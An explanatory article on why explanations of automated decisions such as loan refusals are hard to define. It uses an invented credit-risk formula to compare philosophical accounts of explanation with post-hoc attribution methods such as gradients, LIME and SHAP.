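# Why explanations of automated decisions are hard to specify and are usually added after the model is built

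## What does it mean to explain an automated decision?

Explaining an automated decision means telling someone why a computer model led to a particular outcome for a person, such as a refused loan or a low place in a ranking of job applicants. The model is usually built by machine learning, which fits a function to records of past cases. The function then turns the facts of a new case into a score or some other output. Research on explaining these outputs is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Demand for explanations has grown as these models have spread into lending, medicine and other fields where errors have serious consequences. Yet Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) noted in *AI Explainability 360* that even experts find many of the models hard to explain. People who ask for an explanation seldom specify what would count as one, and developers usually train the model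 for accuracy alone, then use a separate method to produce explanations.

### From a fitted model to a refusal

A lender builds a credit model from records of past loans. Each record lists facts about a borrower and whether that borrower repaid. The facts the model uses are called its features. Fitting the model means adjusting it until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. The fitted model then scores each new applicant's risk of default, meaning failure to repay.

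Whether a lender refuses an applicant depends on both the model's score and a cut-off chosen by people at the lender. FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies technology in lending, describes how lenders sort applicants into tiers by their predicted probability of default and then choose which tiers to approve. With only two tiers, they are choosing a single cut-off. A lender that tolerates more risk could therefore approve the same applicant on the same score.

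The following loan model is invented, and small enough to read in full:

Risk = 10 + 5A + 30C + 40AB

A is 1 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, B is 1 if the applicant's debts exceed 40% of income, and C is 1 if the applicant's credit history is shorter than two years. Otherwise each is 0. The last term multiplies A by B, so it adds 40 points only when an applicant has both a missed payment and high debts. The lender refuses every application with a risk of 50 or more. One applicant has A = B = C = 1, which gives her a risk of 85, so the lender refuses her the loan.

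Anyone who has the formula can check that result by hand, which is seldom possible with real credit models. But the applicant's question, "Why did the lender refuse me?", is still quite ambiguous.

### One decision or the whole model

She might want an account of her own case, which researchers call a local explanation. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all the cases it handles. Jung and Bracke (2019) fitted a machine-learning model to data on 6 million UK mortgages to predict default. In a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, they drew finer distinctions, sorting the explanations people might want from the model into five types.

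Their list begins with explaining the prediction for a single customer. A testing procedure tries out inputs and records the model's outputs without examining its internal workings, and it might find that the high price of one person's house drove that person's prediction. Averaging over thousands of such cases shows what drives the model's predictions in general. A bank manager may also want to know how a new model differs from an older, simpler one. For the mortgages, the two models had much the same main drivers, with a few exceptions such as the interest rate. Someone who wants to understand the mechanics needs to see how the predicted risk changes as one feature changes. This relationship was a straight line in the simple model and an uneven scatter of points in the machine-learning model. The hardest thing to explain is how the model would behave in conditions that its data do not contain,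 such as an interest rate of 10%. The simple model's line can be extended to that rate, but the machine-learning model has no such line, so the bank has to test it there explicitly.

Averaging over many cases can misrepresent individual ones. In the loan formula, high debts add 40 points for an applicant who has missed a payment and nothing for one who has not. An average weight for debt across all applicants would be wrong for both groups.

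Some organisations have tried to specify what an explanation should cover. The data science team of one large financial institution asked four questions about each of its models: which features matter most overall, which features drove a given decision, what is the smallest change to the features that would alter that decision, and whether similar inputs produce the same decision. Arya and colleagues at IBM Research, who trained the team, point out that these questions are far more concrete than a general requirement that a model be explainable. They also learned that their software toolkit had inspired some of the questions. The list therefore partly reflects what existing methods can do, which makes it weaker evidence of what the institution needed.

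### The score and the fact it predicts

The applicant may want to know why her risk score was 85, or why anyone should expect her to default. The formula shows how the score was calculated, but it contains little about the causes of default. It treats a missed payment the same way whether the reason was illness, a lost job or a forgotten bill. Its numbers come from patterns among past borrowers, which can predict default well enough without identifying what makes people stop paying.

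*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) showed that a method suited to explaining the model can do worse at explaining the world, and vice versa. The paper compares two methods of feature attribution, a kind of explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in one output. One method credits only features that the model uses, while the other also credits features that vary together with them in the data.

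For the first test, they fitted a model of default to loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, replaced up to ten of them in turn with their average values, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when they followed the ranking that credited only the features the model used. For the second test, they used gene activity measurements from patients with a blood cancer and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. This time, the ranking that spread credit among related features recovered more of the 40.

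The loan result is close to guaranteed, since changing a feature that a model ignores cannot change its output, and no real applicant can set her age to the average. The two tests are more useful for illustrating the choice. A refused applicant needs an explanation of the bank's particular model, even if that model is wrong, while a biologist wants to understand a disease and might study it equally well with any of several models. Yet researchers have often treated attributions computed from a model as findings about the data behind it.

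Philosophers call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and whatever explains it the *explanans*. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) attributes much of the confusion in the field to researchers leaving the explanandum unclear. It may be the model's prediction, the real outcome that the model predicts, or some element inside the model. The explanans varies too. An answer to the refused applicant could cite facts from her application (the model's inputs), past borrowers who resembled her and the outcomes of their loans (its training data), or the product AB, which equals 1 in her case (an internal variable). In a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple computing units, the corresponding internal values often have no obvious name.

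The link between the explanans and the explanandum may be a mere association, or it may be stronger, where the explanans is a cause that makes a difference to the explanandum. Freiesleben and König think people usually want the cause, but concede that it is harder to establish.

They also distinguish explanation from justification. A justification gives good reasons for a decision, while an explanation gives the reasons that produced it. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that people with heavy debts are a poor risk. That may be a good reason to refuse her, but if the formula has no term for debt, the letter justifies the refusal without explaining it.

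### Who is asking, and what for

An explanation also needs a recipient. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) reduces explanation to an explainer, a matter to be explained and an "explainee" who wants to understand it. Four kinds of explainee recur in writing on credit: the applicant, the loan officer, the developer and the regulator. Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), for example, built models of home equity credit risk and analysed separately what loan companies, regulators, applicants and data scientists would need explained.

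The refused applicant wants to know why she was refused and, as Arya and colleagues put it, to have some idea of what she could do to reverse the refusal. She may also want to dispute it, for instance because the record of a missed payment is wrong. She does not need the whole formula for either purpose, and she may not be interested in the model's decisions about other people.

A loan officer who has the final say must judge whether to accept the score. IBM's toolkit came with a web demonstration, based on real home equity applications, that let the officer compare an applicant with earlier customers. For an applicant named Robert, the screen listed three people from the training data, all of whom had defaulted, and rated how closely each resembled him on a scale from 0 to 1. The closest match was rated 0.690 and the other two about 0.11. An officer could reasonably conclude that only one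 of the three cases is very informative about Robert.

Developers want explanations to help them find faults. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists debugging, choosing features and improving training data among developers' uses for them. A developer might check whether the loan formula's 40 points for having both missed payments and high debts are based on thousands of past borrowers or only a handful. The applicant's letter, however accurate, would not help the developer check this.

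The regulator is concerned with whether the system as a whole complies with the law. For instance, short credit histories may be especially common among young applicants, so the 30 points attached to C could disadvantage them as a group even though the formula does not include age. No explanation of a single refusal would reveal this. Financial regulators also worry about lenders and insurers underpricing risk without noticing. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, accordingly matches global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers.

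These pairings are sensible, but they rest largely on the judgement of the people who propose them. Arya and colleagues, for instance, built their demonstration to illustrate rather than test the claim that different people need different explanations. A person in a single role may also need different explanations at different times. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) describes a doctor who uses a model to assess patients' risk. She wants an overview of the system when she first learns to use it, and the reasoning about a particular patient when she treats that patient.

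Even for one person and one decision, different purposes can require conflicting explanations. Freiesleben and König give the example of age. An explanation meant to tell a refused applicant what to change should leave out her age, because she cannot become younger. But if the explanation is meant to help her contest the refusal, age may be the most important thing to mention, since age discrimination could be her best ground for complaint.

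### Explaining afterwards, or building a model that people can follow

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. A black box is a model that outsiders cannot inspect or that is too complicated to understand. When people can only vary its inputs and observe its outputs, post-hoc explanations are the only kind available. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, classifies most techniques as post-hoc and warns that their explanations may lack faithfulness, meaning that they may not match what the model computes.

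An interpretable model is one whose designers restrict its form in advance so that a person can follow how it reaches its output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite decision trees, which apply a series of if-then rules, and generalised additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each feature. The invented loan formula is also interpretable, although it is not a sum of separate contributions because it includes the product AB.

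Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, found that researchers use "post-hoc" fairly consistently but use its opposite, "ante-hoc", for several different things. It can mean a model that is transparent by nature, a model whose form obeys the constraints of a particular field, or any system in which the same model produces both the prediction and the explanation. The 2025 survey uses "ante-hoc" for models with explanation designed into them, such as those with a concept bottleneck, a layer that makes the output depend on variables labelled with human concepts. It argues that these models should not be called inherently interpretable, as some authors do, because they need deliberate additions to become explainable.

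Sokol and Vogt also argue that interpretability always presupposes an interpreter. A decision tree with thousands of branches is open to inspection, but nobody can understand it as a whole. A separate program can extract the few rules that apply to one case, and those rules will accurately reflect the tree even though the program extracted them after training. People can also misread a small tree. Sokol and Vogt cite an experiment in which people shown a diagram of a tree tended to pick the feature at its top as the most important, which it need not be.

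"Explainable" and "interpretable" also have no settled usage. Arya and colleagues use them more or less interchangeably. For Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, explainability concerns why a model produced an output and interpretability concerns how its inner workings led there, but they acknowledge that the US standards body NIST assigns "how" and "why" the other way round. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with only 15 people from industry and academia, of whom 10 tied explainability to a model's output regardless of its inner workings, and 10 tied interpretability to an understanding of the model itself. *GFGE* (2026) applies "interpretable" to models and "explainable" to results. A model is interpretable to the degree that an observer understands the mechanisms relevant to a question, and a result is explainable if someone can construct an account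 of it for a specified question and audience. Neither property guarantees that the account is faithful.

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats explaining as a second step that relates an already interpreted component or behaviour of the model to knowledge of the field. By this definition, a model is not, in general, explainable unless it is interpretable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, however, hold that a model can be explained even when nobody can trace its inner workings, by describing how it behaves and giving reasons for its outputs. Under their definition, a lender with a black-box model could call its refusals explainable if it could give that kind of account, even if nobody at the lender could follow the calculation.

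## Why is there no agreed definition of a good explanation?

The dispute over the word "explainable" follows a much older one about explanation itself. Philosophers of science have proposed several accounts of what makes an explanation good, and these lead to different answers even for a case as simple as the loan refusal. Psychologists have studied what people ask for and accept as explanations, and their findings differ from the philosophers' accounts. Machine-learning researchers inherited these disagreements, and they also want explanations for conflicting purposes.

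### Derivations and causes

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published the most influential early account of explanation in 1948. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they treated an explanation as a deductive argument from true premises to the thing being explained. At least one premise must be a law of nature that the argument needs. On this account, a good explanation shows that, given the premises, one should have expected the event.

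The loan refusal seems to fit Hempel's account, because it follows deductively from the formula, the cut-off of 50 and three facts about the applicant. But it is unclear whether the formula counts as a law. Hempel contrasted the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the statement that all members of a certain school board are bald, which would be true only by accident. The lender's formula is somewhere between the two, since it applies to every applicant, including future ones, but the lender could change it tomorrow. Hempel never found a satisfactory way to separate laws from accidents, and no later proposal has won general acceptance.

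Even if the formula counts as a law, the account allows explanations that cite irrelevant facts. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave the example of a man who takes birth control pills. No man who takes them becomes pregnant, so one can validly deduce that he will not, but the pills are not the reason. Similarly, an argument that lists all three facts about the loan applicant is valid, but her short credit history made no difference to the refusal. It added 30 points to her risk score, but with her missed payment and high debts she would have scored 55 even with a long history, and the lender would still have refused her. No applicant can score above 45 unless they have both a missed payment and high debts.

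Deductions can also run in the wrong direction. One can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. In the loan model, only an applicant with all three features can score 85, so someone could deduce from that score alone that the applicant had missed a payment. The score does not explain why she missed it.

Salmon's first remedy, in 1971, was to allow only facts that change the probability of the outcome. To explain a case, one divides the group into subgroups until no further fact changes the probability within any of them, and then states which subgroup the case belongs to. The refusal needs only two subgroups, because the lender refuses everyone with both a missed payment and high debts, and nobody else. Credit history is left out of the explanation, but it would be included if the lender lowered the cut-off to 40, because a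 short history alone is enough to reach 40.

Probabilities do not identify causes, however, because different causal arrangements can produce the same statistics. Salmon later required an explanation to trace the physical processes and interactions that led to the event. For the refusal, this might mean following the applicant's data from the form through the lender's computers to the letter. Christopher Hitchcock objected that such a trace does not show which properties matter. A billiard ball carries chalk marks as well as momentum into a collision, and Salmon's account gives no reason to treat only the momentum as relevant. Similarly, the applicant's reference number passes through the lender's computers along with her debts, and the trace does not show which of them affected the decision.

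A complete trace can also omit something important. Following every molecule in a container of gas would not reveal that a huge number of other paths would have produced the same pressure. Similarly, a log of every step in calculating the applicant's 85 would not show that 55 would also have led to refusal.

### When the question decides the answer

Bas van Fraassen thought these theories left out the person asking. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), he defined an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which he divided into three parts. The topic is the fact being asked about, here the refusal. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the asker has in mind. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason counts, such as the events that led to the fact or the function it serves.

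Changing the contrast class can change the correct answer. Suppose a neighbour also missed a payment and has a short credit history, but his debts are low, so his risk is 45 and the lender approves him. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her rather than him, the answer is her debts. A colleague has high debts and a short history but has missed no payments, which gives a risk of 40. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her rather than the colleague, the answer is her missed payment. If she asks why she scored 85 rather than 55, the answer is her short credit history, which had no bearing on the refusal.

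Van Fraassen also proposed judging an answer by whether it is likely to be true, whether it favours what happened over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. He described a university that admitted a smaller share of women than men because women tended to apply to departments with lower admission rates. If it rejected Janet, "she applied in history" is a better explanation than "she is a woman", because once we know the department, her sex no longer changes her odds of rejection. He had no formula for weighing these criteria and doubted that combining them into one measure would be worthwhile.

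Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation, so someone who accepted astrology could explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that accepted science excludes astrology, but science does not settle whether a lender may answer, "Your application did not meet our criteria." Critics of the pragmatic view can also accept that people's interests determine which question they ask but deny that those interests determine what counts as an answer. The critics seem to be right about the loan formula, since arithmetic settles each of the comparisons above once someone has stated it.

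Peter Achinstein went further than van Fraassen and treated explaining as something one person does for another. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, he held that a speaker explains something only if they intend to make it understandable by getting the listener to know that the answer is correct. A suitable answer therefore depends on the listener's purposes. Someone who asks why the power has gone out usually wants to get it back on, and the equations of electromagnetism would not help. Achinstein also excluded correct answers that convey nothing to the listener. For him, saying that light travels at 186,000 miles per second does not explain its speed, but saying that it could circle the Earth seven and a half times in a second might.

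By this standard, "your risk was 85" is a poor explanation for an applicant who has never seen the scale. The lender would do better to tell her that she was 35 points over the limit and that 40 of her points came from the combination of a missed payment and high debts. But Achinstein never made very clear what an answer must contain to produce understanding, so his account is little help to a lender choosing between two letters that are both true and readable.

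The Stanford encyclopedia raises the possibility that no single theory of explanation will fit every field, because what researchers accept as an explanation varies between disciplines. If that is true of physics and biology, lending and medicine may also need different kinds of explanation.

### What people want from an explanation

Most researchers in explainable AI have relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, compared this to letting the inmates run the asylum, because the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge which explanations help everyone else. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and drew four main findings.

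People ask why one thing happened rather than another, much as van Fraassen proposed. They rarely expect a complete list of causes. They pick one or two from what may be an endless number, and various biases influence which ones they pick. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and a statistical generalisation satisfies them only if a causal explanation comes with it. They also treat explanation as part of a conversation, in which the explainer takes account of what the other person already believes.

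The second finding conflicts with Hempel and Oppenheim's demand for a full derivation, and it makes the choice of causes very important. A lender giving the applicant one reason might choose her short credit history, because its 30 points are the most that any feature adds by itself. She could then wait until her history was long enough, apply again with everything else unchanged, and be refused again with a score of 55. The finding about probabilities raises a different problem, because credit models rely on statistical patterns and the lender may have no causal explanation of default to offer.

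Miller presents his findings on how people explain things to each other as a good place to start. They are much weaker as a standard of quality, because people are easily satisfied. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) cites 1978 work by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who found that people would accept "placebic" information, which has the grammatical form of an explanation but no real content. An example would be "We refused your loan because we were unable to approve it." An explanation that suits human habits can therefore be empty or false.

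### Several aims under one name

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning, even though researchers use it as if it were a technical term. They want different things from it: a reason to trust a model, clues about causes in the world, a way to tell whether the model will still work when conditions change, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a way to check that decisions are fair.

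These aims can have different requirements, and they sometimes conflict. If trust only means confidence that the model is accurate, good test results should be enough and an explanation adds nothing. Advice that helps applicants can also make a model less reliable. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. If enough people do this, the score may stop predicting who will repay.

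Researchers also disagree about which models are interpretable, partly because they mean different things by the word. Lipton distinguishes between being able to work through the whole model in one's head, being able to give each part a meaning, and understanding how the training procedure behaves. The common claim that linear models, which add up weighted features, are more interpretable than neural networks is true of the training procedure. But a linear model with a very large number of features can be harder to work through than a small neural network, and it often needs heavily processed features that mean little to anyone. Even weights that are easy to read can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age and immune problems.

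Lipton thinks people ask for interpretability when what they have trained a model to do differs from what they want. An employer may want a hiring model to be ethical and legal as well as to pick productive workers, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a mathematical function. If someone did, developers could add that function to the training objective.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) built a general argument on the same idea. They say that people need explanations when the statement of the problem is incomplete. Some systems don't need them, such as a machine that sorts mail by postal code, because mistakes matter little or because long experience has shown that the system works. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but they can't make such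 a calculation for a consideration that was left out of the problem. For example, when a lender wants a fair model for approving loans, its idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode fully, and the data may contain biases that nobody considered. Explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible.

*Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018) argues that developers usually leave interpretability out of the training objective because it is hard to quantify.

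A lender that wants explanations to reveal unfair treatment can specify them completely only if it can list every kind of unfairness in advance. With such a list, however, it could test the model for each kind directly and would no longer need explanations for that purpose.

The lender can still specify what an explanation must contain without knowing what people will find in it. If it published the whole formula, for example, a reader might notice the disadvantage to young applicants even if nobody had thought to test for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention a real case in which word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, turned out to contain gender bias that nobody had put there on purpose. They also suggest judging explanations by their results, such as whether people who use them find more errors, which doesn't require a complete list of errors either. The incompleteness argument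 therefore means that nobody can guarantee an explanation will expose every problem that matters, but people can still set precise requirements for its content and use.

Not every request for an explanation comes from a gap of this kind. An applicant who wants to check whether the lender recorded her missed payment correctly knows what she is looking for. Some gaps also close over time. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that researchers have formally defined certain kinds of fairness and privacy, which allowed rigorous work on them that didn't need interpretability.

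### Properties that conflict

People want explanations to be faithful, complete, short, stable, useful and convincing, but an explanation often can't be all of these at once. The full loan formula is faithful and complete, but unsuitable for a letter to an applicant. "You missed a payment and your debts are high" is short and accurately explains the refusal, but it omits 30 of the applicant's 85 points. She also can't undo the missed payment, so a letter meant to tell her what to do next might mention only her debts.

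Stability can also conflict with faithfulness. Suppose two applicants have both missed a payment and differ only in their debts, which are 39% of income for one and 41% for the other. The missed payment adds 5 points for the first applicant and 45 for the second. Most people would expect such similar applicants to receive similar explanations, but faithful explanations have to differ as sharply as the model's treatment of the missed payment does.

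The most serious conflict is between faithfulness and plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that many researchers confuse the two or do not say which they mean. For instance, a developer can train a second program on explanations written by people to produce fluent reasons for a model's decisions. These reasons may be highly plausible, but nothing in the method ensures they are faithful.

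Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge believes that the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because an implausible one would at least put the judge on guard. Lipton has a similar worry about explanations optimised to please people, and compares them to the reasons given by admissions officers who attribute their decisions to applicants' "leadership" or "originality" when these words hide racial or gender discrimination.

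A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

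A faithful explanation can also be valuable because it is implausible. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk, probably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The explanation "This patient is at lower risk because she has asthma" would sound absurd to a doctor and warn them not to use the model to decide who needs urgent care, whereas a more plausible explanation might hide the problem.

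Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human judgement to assess whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is convincing for large neural networks but less so for simple models. A lender's employee who understands the loan formula could easily check a letter explaining a decision to an applicant who does not understand it.

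Faithfulness is also hard to define, because it is unclear what a model's "reasoning" is. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing work relied on three assumptions, which they did not necessarily endorse. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. In the loan example, a rule that refuses everyone with a missed payment and high debts makes exactly the same decisions as the formula with its cut-off of 50, but does not use credit history. Under this assumption, the rule and the formula should have the same explanation if "predictions" means decisions, but not if it means scores.

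Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The last is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. The loan formula violates this last assumption because it includes the product AB.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation method will ever be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. Researchers can therefore keep finding counterexamples to every method, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider unproductive. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks or kinds of input, and ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful. That seems sensible, but how faithful a method must be depends on what the explanation is for.

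### A definition for each purpose

Perhaps nobody needs a general definition. Gilpin and colleagues argue that people should judge an explanation by its role, its audience and what the system can report about itself. They imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its sensor readings, while the passenger wants to know that the crash was meant to save a life. A court needs to establish who is responsible for the damage. An explanation that satisfied one of them could be useless to the others, so it makes little sense to ask which is best in general.

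Lipton concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say which meaning they intend. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) credits the papers by Lipton and by Doshi-Velez and Kim with clarifying definitions and aims, but focuses on how to do good research. A narrow purpose is much easier to work with, because there is an obvious test for "help loan officers find data-entry errors" but not for "explain the model".

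But naming a purpose does not settle how to trade one property against another. For example, one letter meant to help the applicant contest her refusal could be short but slightly inaccurate, while another could be exact but hard to read. It is also unclear what to do when a single letter has to serve several purposes, such as helping her both contest the decision and improve her next application.

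It also matters who chooses the purpose. Gilpin and colleagues include comforting users among the roles of explanations, and they warn that people can come to trust a system that isn't trustworthy. A lender might decide that its letters should reduce complaints, and a vague but sympathetic letter could do that better than an accurate one. Kitcher and Salmon's objection to van Fraassen also applies here. If the lender's purpose is the only standard, the vague letter is a good explanation, and anyone who disagrees must appeal to a requirement the lender did not choose, such as faithfulness.

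## Why do explanation methods give different reasons for the same decision?

Lenders usually use a feature attribution method to find the reasons they give in refusal letters. Depending on the method, either the refused applicant's missed payment or her short credit history can come first, even though the model, the applicant and the score of 85 stay the same. The rankings differ because the methods compare her with different cases and use different rules to divide the points between features.

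### Gradients and LIME

The gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay the same. If A, B and C in the loan formula could take fractional values, the risk would change at a rate of 5 + 40B for A, 40A for B and 30 for C. The applicant has A = B = 1, so her gradients are 45, 40 and 30, and the missed payment ranks first. Gradients suit neural networks, whose outputs mostly change gradually. They do not help with decision trees, whose outputs stay flat and then jump, making the gradient zero almost everywhere.

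Several methods modify the gradient. Gradient × Input multiplies it by the feature's value. SmoothGrad averages it over many copies of the case with a little random noise in each. Integrated Gradients compares the case being explained with a reference case, called the baseline. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the case, then multiplies each feature's average by the feature's change from the baseline. If the baseline is an applicant with A = B = C = 0, the rate for A rises from 5 to 45 along this line and averages 25. The rate for B rises from 0 to 40 and averages 20, while the rate for C stays at 30, so credit history now comes first.

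*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model around one case. It needs only the original model's outputs, so it works on any model. LIME makes many copies of the case with altered features and records the original model's output for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the features to these outputs, counting the copies closest to the case more heavily. The features with the largest weights become the explanation.

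The loan formula allows only eight kinds of applicant, so the fit is easy to work out. The weight for the missed payment is 5 plus 40 times the weighted share of neighbours with high debts, and the weight for high debts is 40 times the weighted share with a missed payment. If all eight count equally, both shares are one half, and the weights are 25 for the missed payment, 20 for high debts and 30 for credit history. If each altered feature cuts a neighbour's influence to a ninth, both shares rise to nine tenths and the weights become 41, 36 and 30. The largest weight therefore moves from credit history to the missed payment, and nothing in the loan model determines how quickly a neighbour's influence should fall off. With more features, LIME has to use a random sample of neighbours, and a new sample can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not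 to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its members. In SHAP, the features are the members and the model's output is what they produce together. Let v(S) be the output when the features in a set S have the applicant's values and all the others have baseline values. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is:

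φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins them. As *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out, one can get the same result by switching the features from their baseline values to the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds.

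The Shapley formula is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The attributions must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output (efficiency). Two features that add the same amount to every set of other features must receive equal credit (symmetry). A feature that never changes the output must receive no credit (the null player axiom). If a model is the sum of two other models, each feature's credit must be the sum of its credits in those two (additivity). This uniqueness is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but it holds only once someone has defined v, the function that assigns a value to each set of features, and the axioms do not determine which baseline to use in that definition.

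### The loan refusal worked through

The most direct way to measure a feature's importance is to set it to 0 and see how far the risk falls. Without the missed payment, the applicant's risk would be 10 + 30 = 40, a fall of 45. Without the high debts, it would be 10 + 5 + 30 = 45, a fall of 40. With a long credit history, it would be 10 + 5 + 40 = 55, a fall of 30. These falls match her gradients because the formula is linear in each feature when the other two are fixed. They add up to 115, but her risk is only 75 points higher than that of an applicant with none of the three problems. The sum is larger because it counts the 40 points for having both a missed payment and high debts twice.

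Shapley values remove the double counting. Starting from a baseline of A = B = C = 0, the features add these amounts in the six possible orders:

| Order of switching | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 45 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 45 | 0 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 40 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 45 | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 25 | 20 | 30 |

Whichever of A and B comes later collects the 40 points they produce together, so on average each receives 20. Credit history now leads.

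If the baseline is instead an applicant with high debts and no other problem, then A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0. Her risk is also 10, which leaves the same 75 points to divide. B is the same for both applicants, so it adds nothing, and the explanation no longer includes the debts. A adds 45 in every order and C adds 30, so the missed payment is again the largest factor.

| Question | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
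| How far would the risk fall if only this fact were different? | 45 | 40 | 30 |
| How do the 75 points between her and an applicant with no problems divide up, averaged over all orders? | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| How do the 75 points between her and an applicant with only high debts divide up? | 45 | 0 | 30 |

All three rows are correct, but each method measures something different, and a reader who confuses them can make serious mistakes. Someone who saw 25 beside the missed payment might subtract it from 85, get 60, and conclude that the lender would have refused the applicant even with a clean record. In fact, her risk would have been 40, and the lender would have approved her.

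These numbers also don't explain the refusal itself, because they divide up the score. Suppose the output is instead 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and the applicant is compared with one who has no problems. The Shapley values are then one half for the missed payment, one half for the debts and zero for credit history, which had the largest value when the same method explained the score.

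A baseline can also change by accident. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that developers commonly use a baseline in which every feature is zero, although the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. If the lender's database recorded low debts as 1 and high debts as 0, the all-zeros baseline would be an applicant with high debts. That data-entry choice would change the explanation from 25, 20 and 30 to 45, 0 and 30.

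SHAP usually compares a case with many reference cases. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that when SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones, the result is the average of the Shapley values against each reference case. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with past borrowers who had long credit histories and no missed payments. Credit history is the top reason if none of those borrowers had high debts, but the missed payment is the top reason if more than a quarter of them did.

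Developers must also decide how to fill in the features that are not in S. The marginal version draws their values from the data without regard to the features in S, while the conditional version draws values that tend to occur with those in S. Suppose the lender also records whether applicants are under 25, but the formula ignores this. Suppose half of all applicants have short histories, regardless of their debts and payment records, and these are exactly the applicants under 25. The applicant's short history puts her 15 points above the average. The marginal version attributes all 15 points to credit history, but the conditional version attributes 7.5 to credit history and 7.5 to her age, even though the model never uses age.

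Researchers disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues state that practitioners mainly use the marginal version, which the paper calls "interventional", because it is much simpler to estimate. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" only for another version, which fills in features by following the causal structure of the data. A letter that cites only "SHAP values" therefore doesn't show which calculation the lender used.

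### How often methods disagreed in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies to find out whether such conflicts trouble people who use these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. All but one thought that the sizes of the numbers from different methods were not comparable. The data scientists saw a disagreement when the methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

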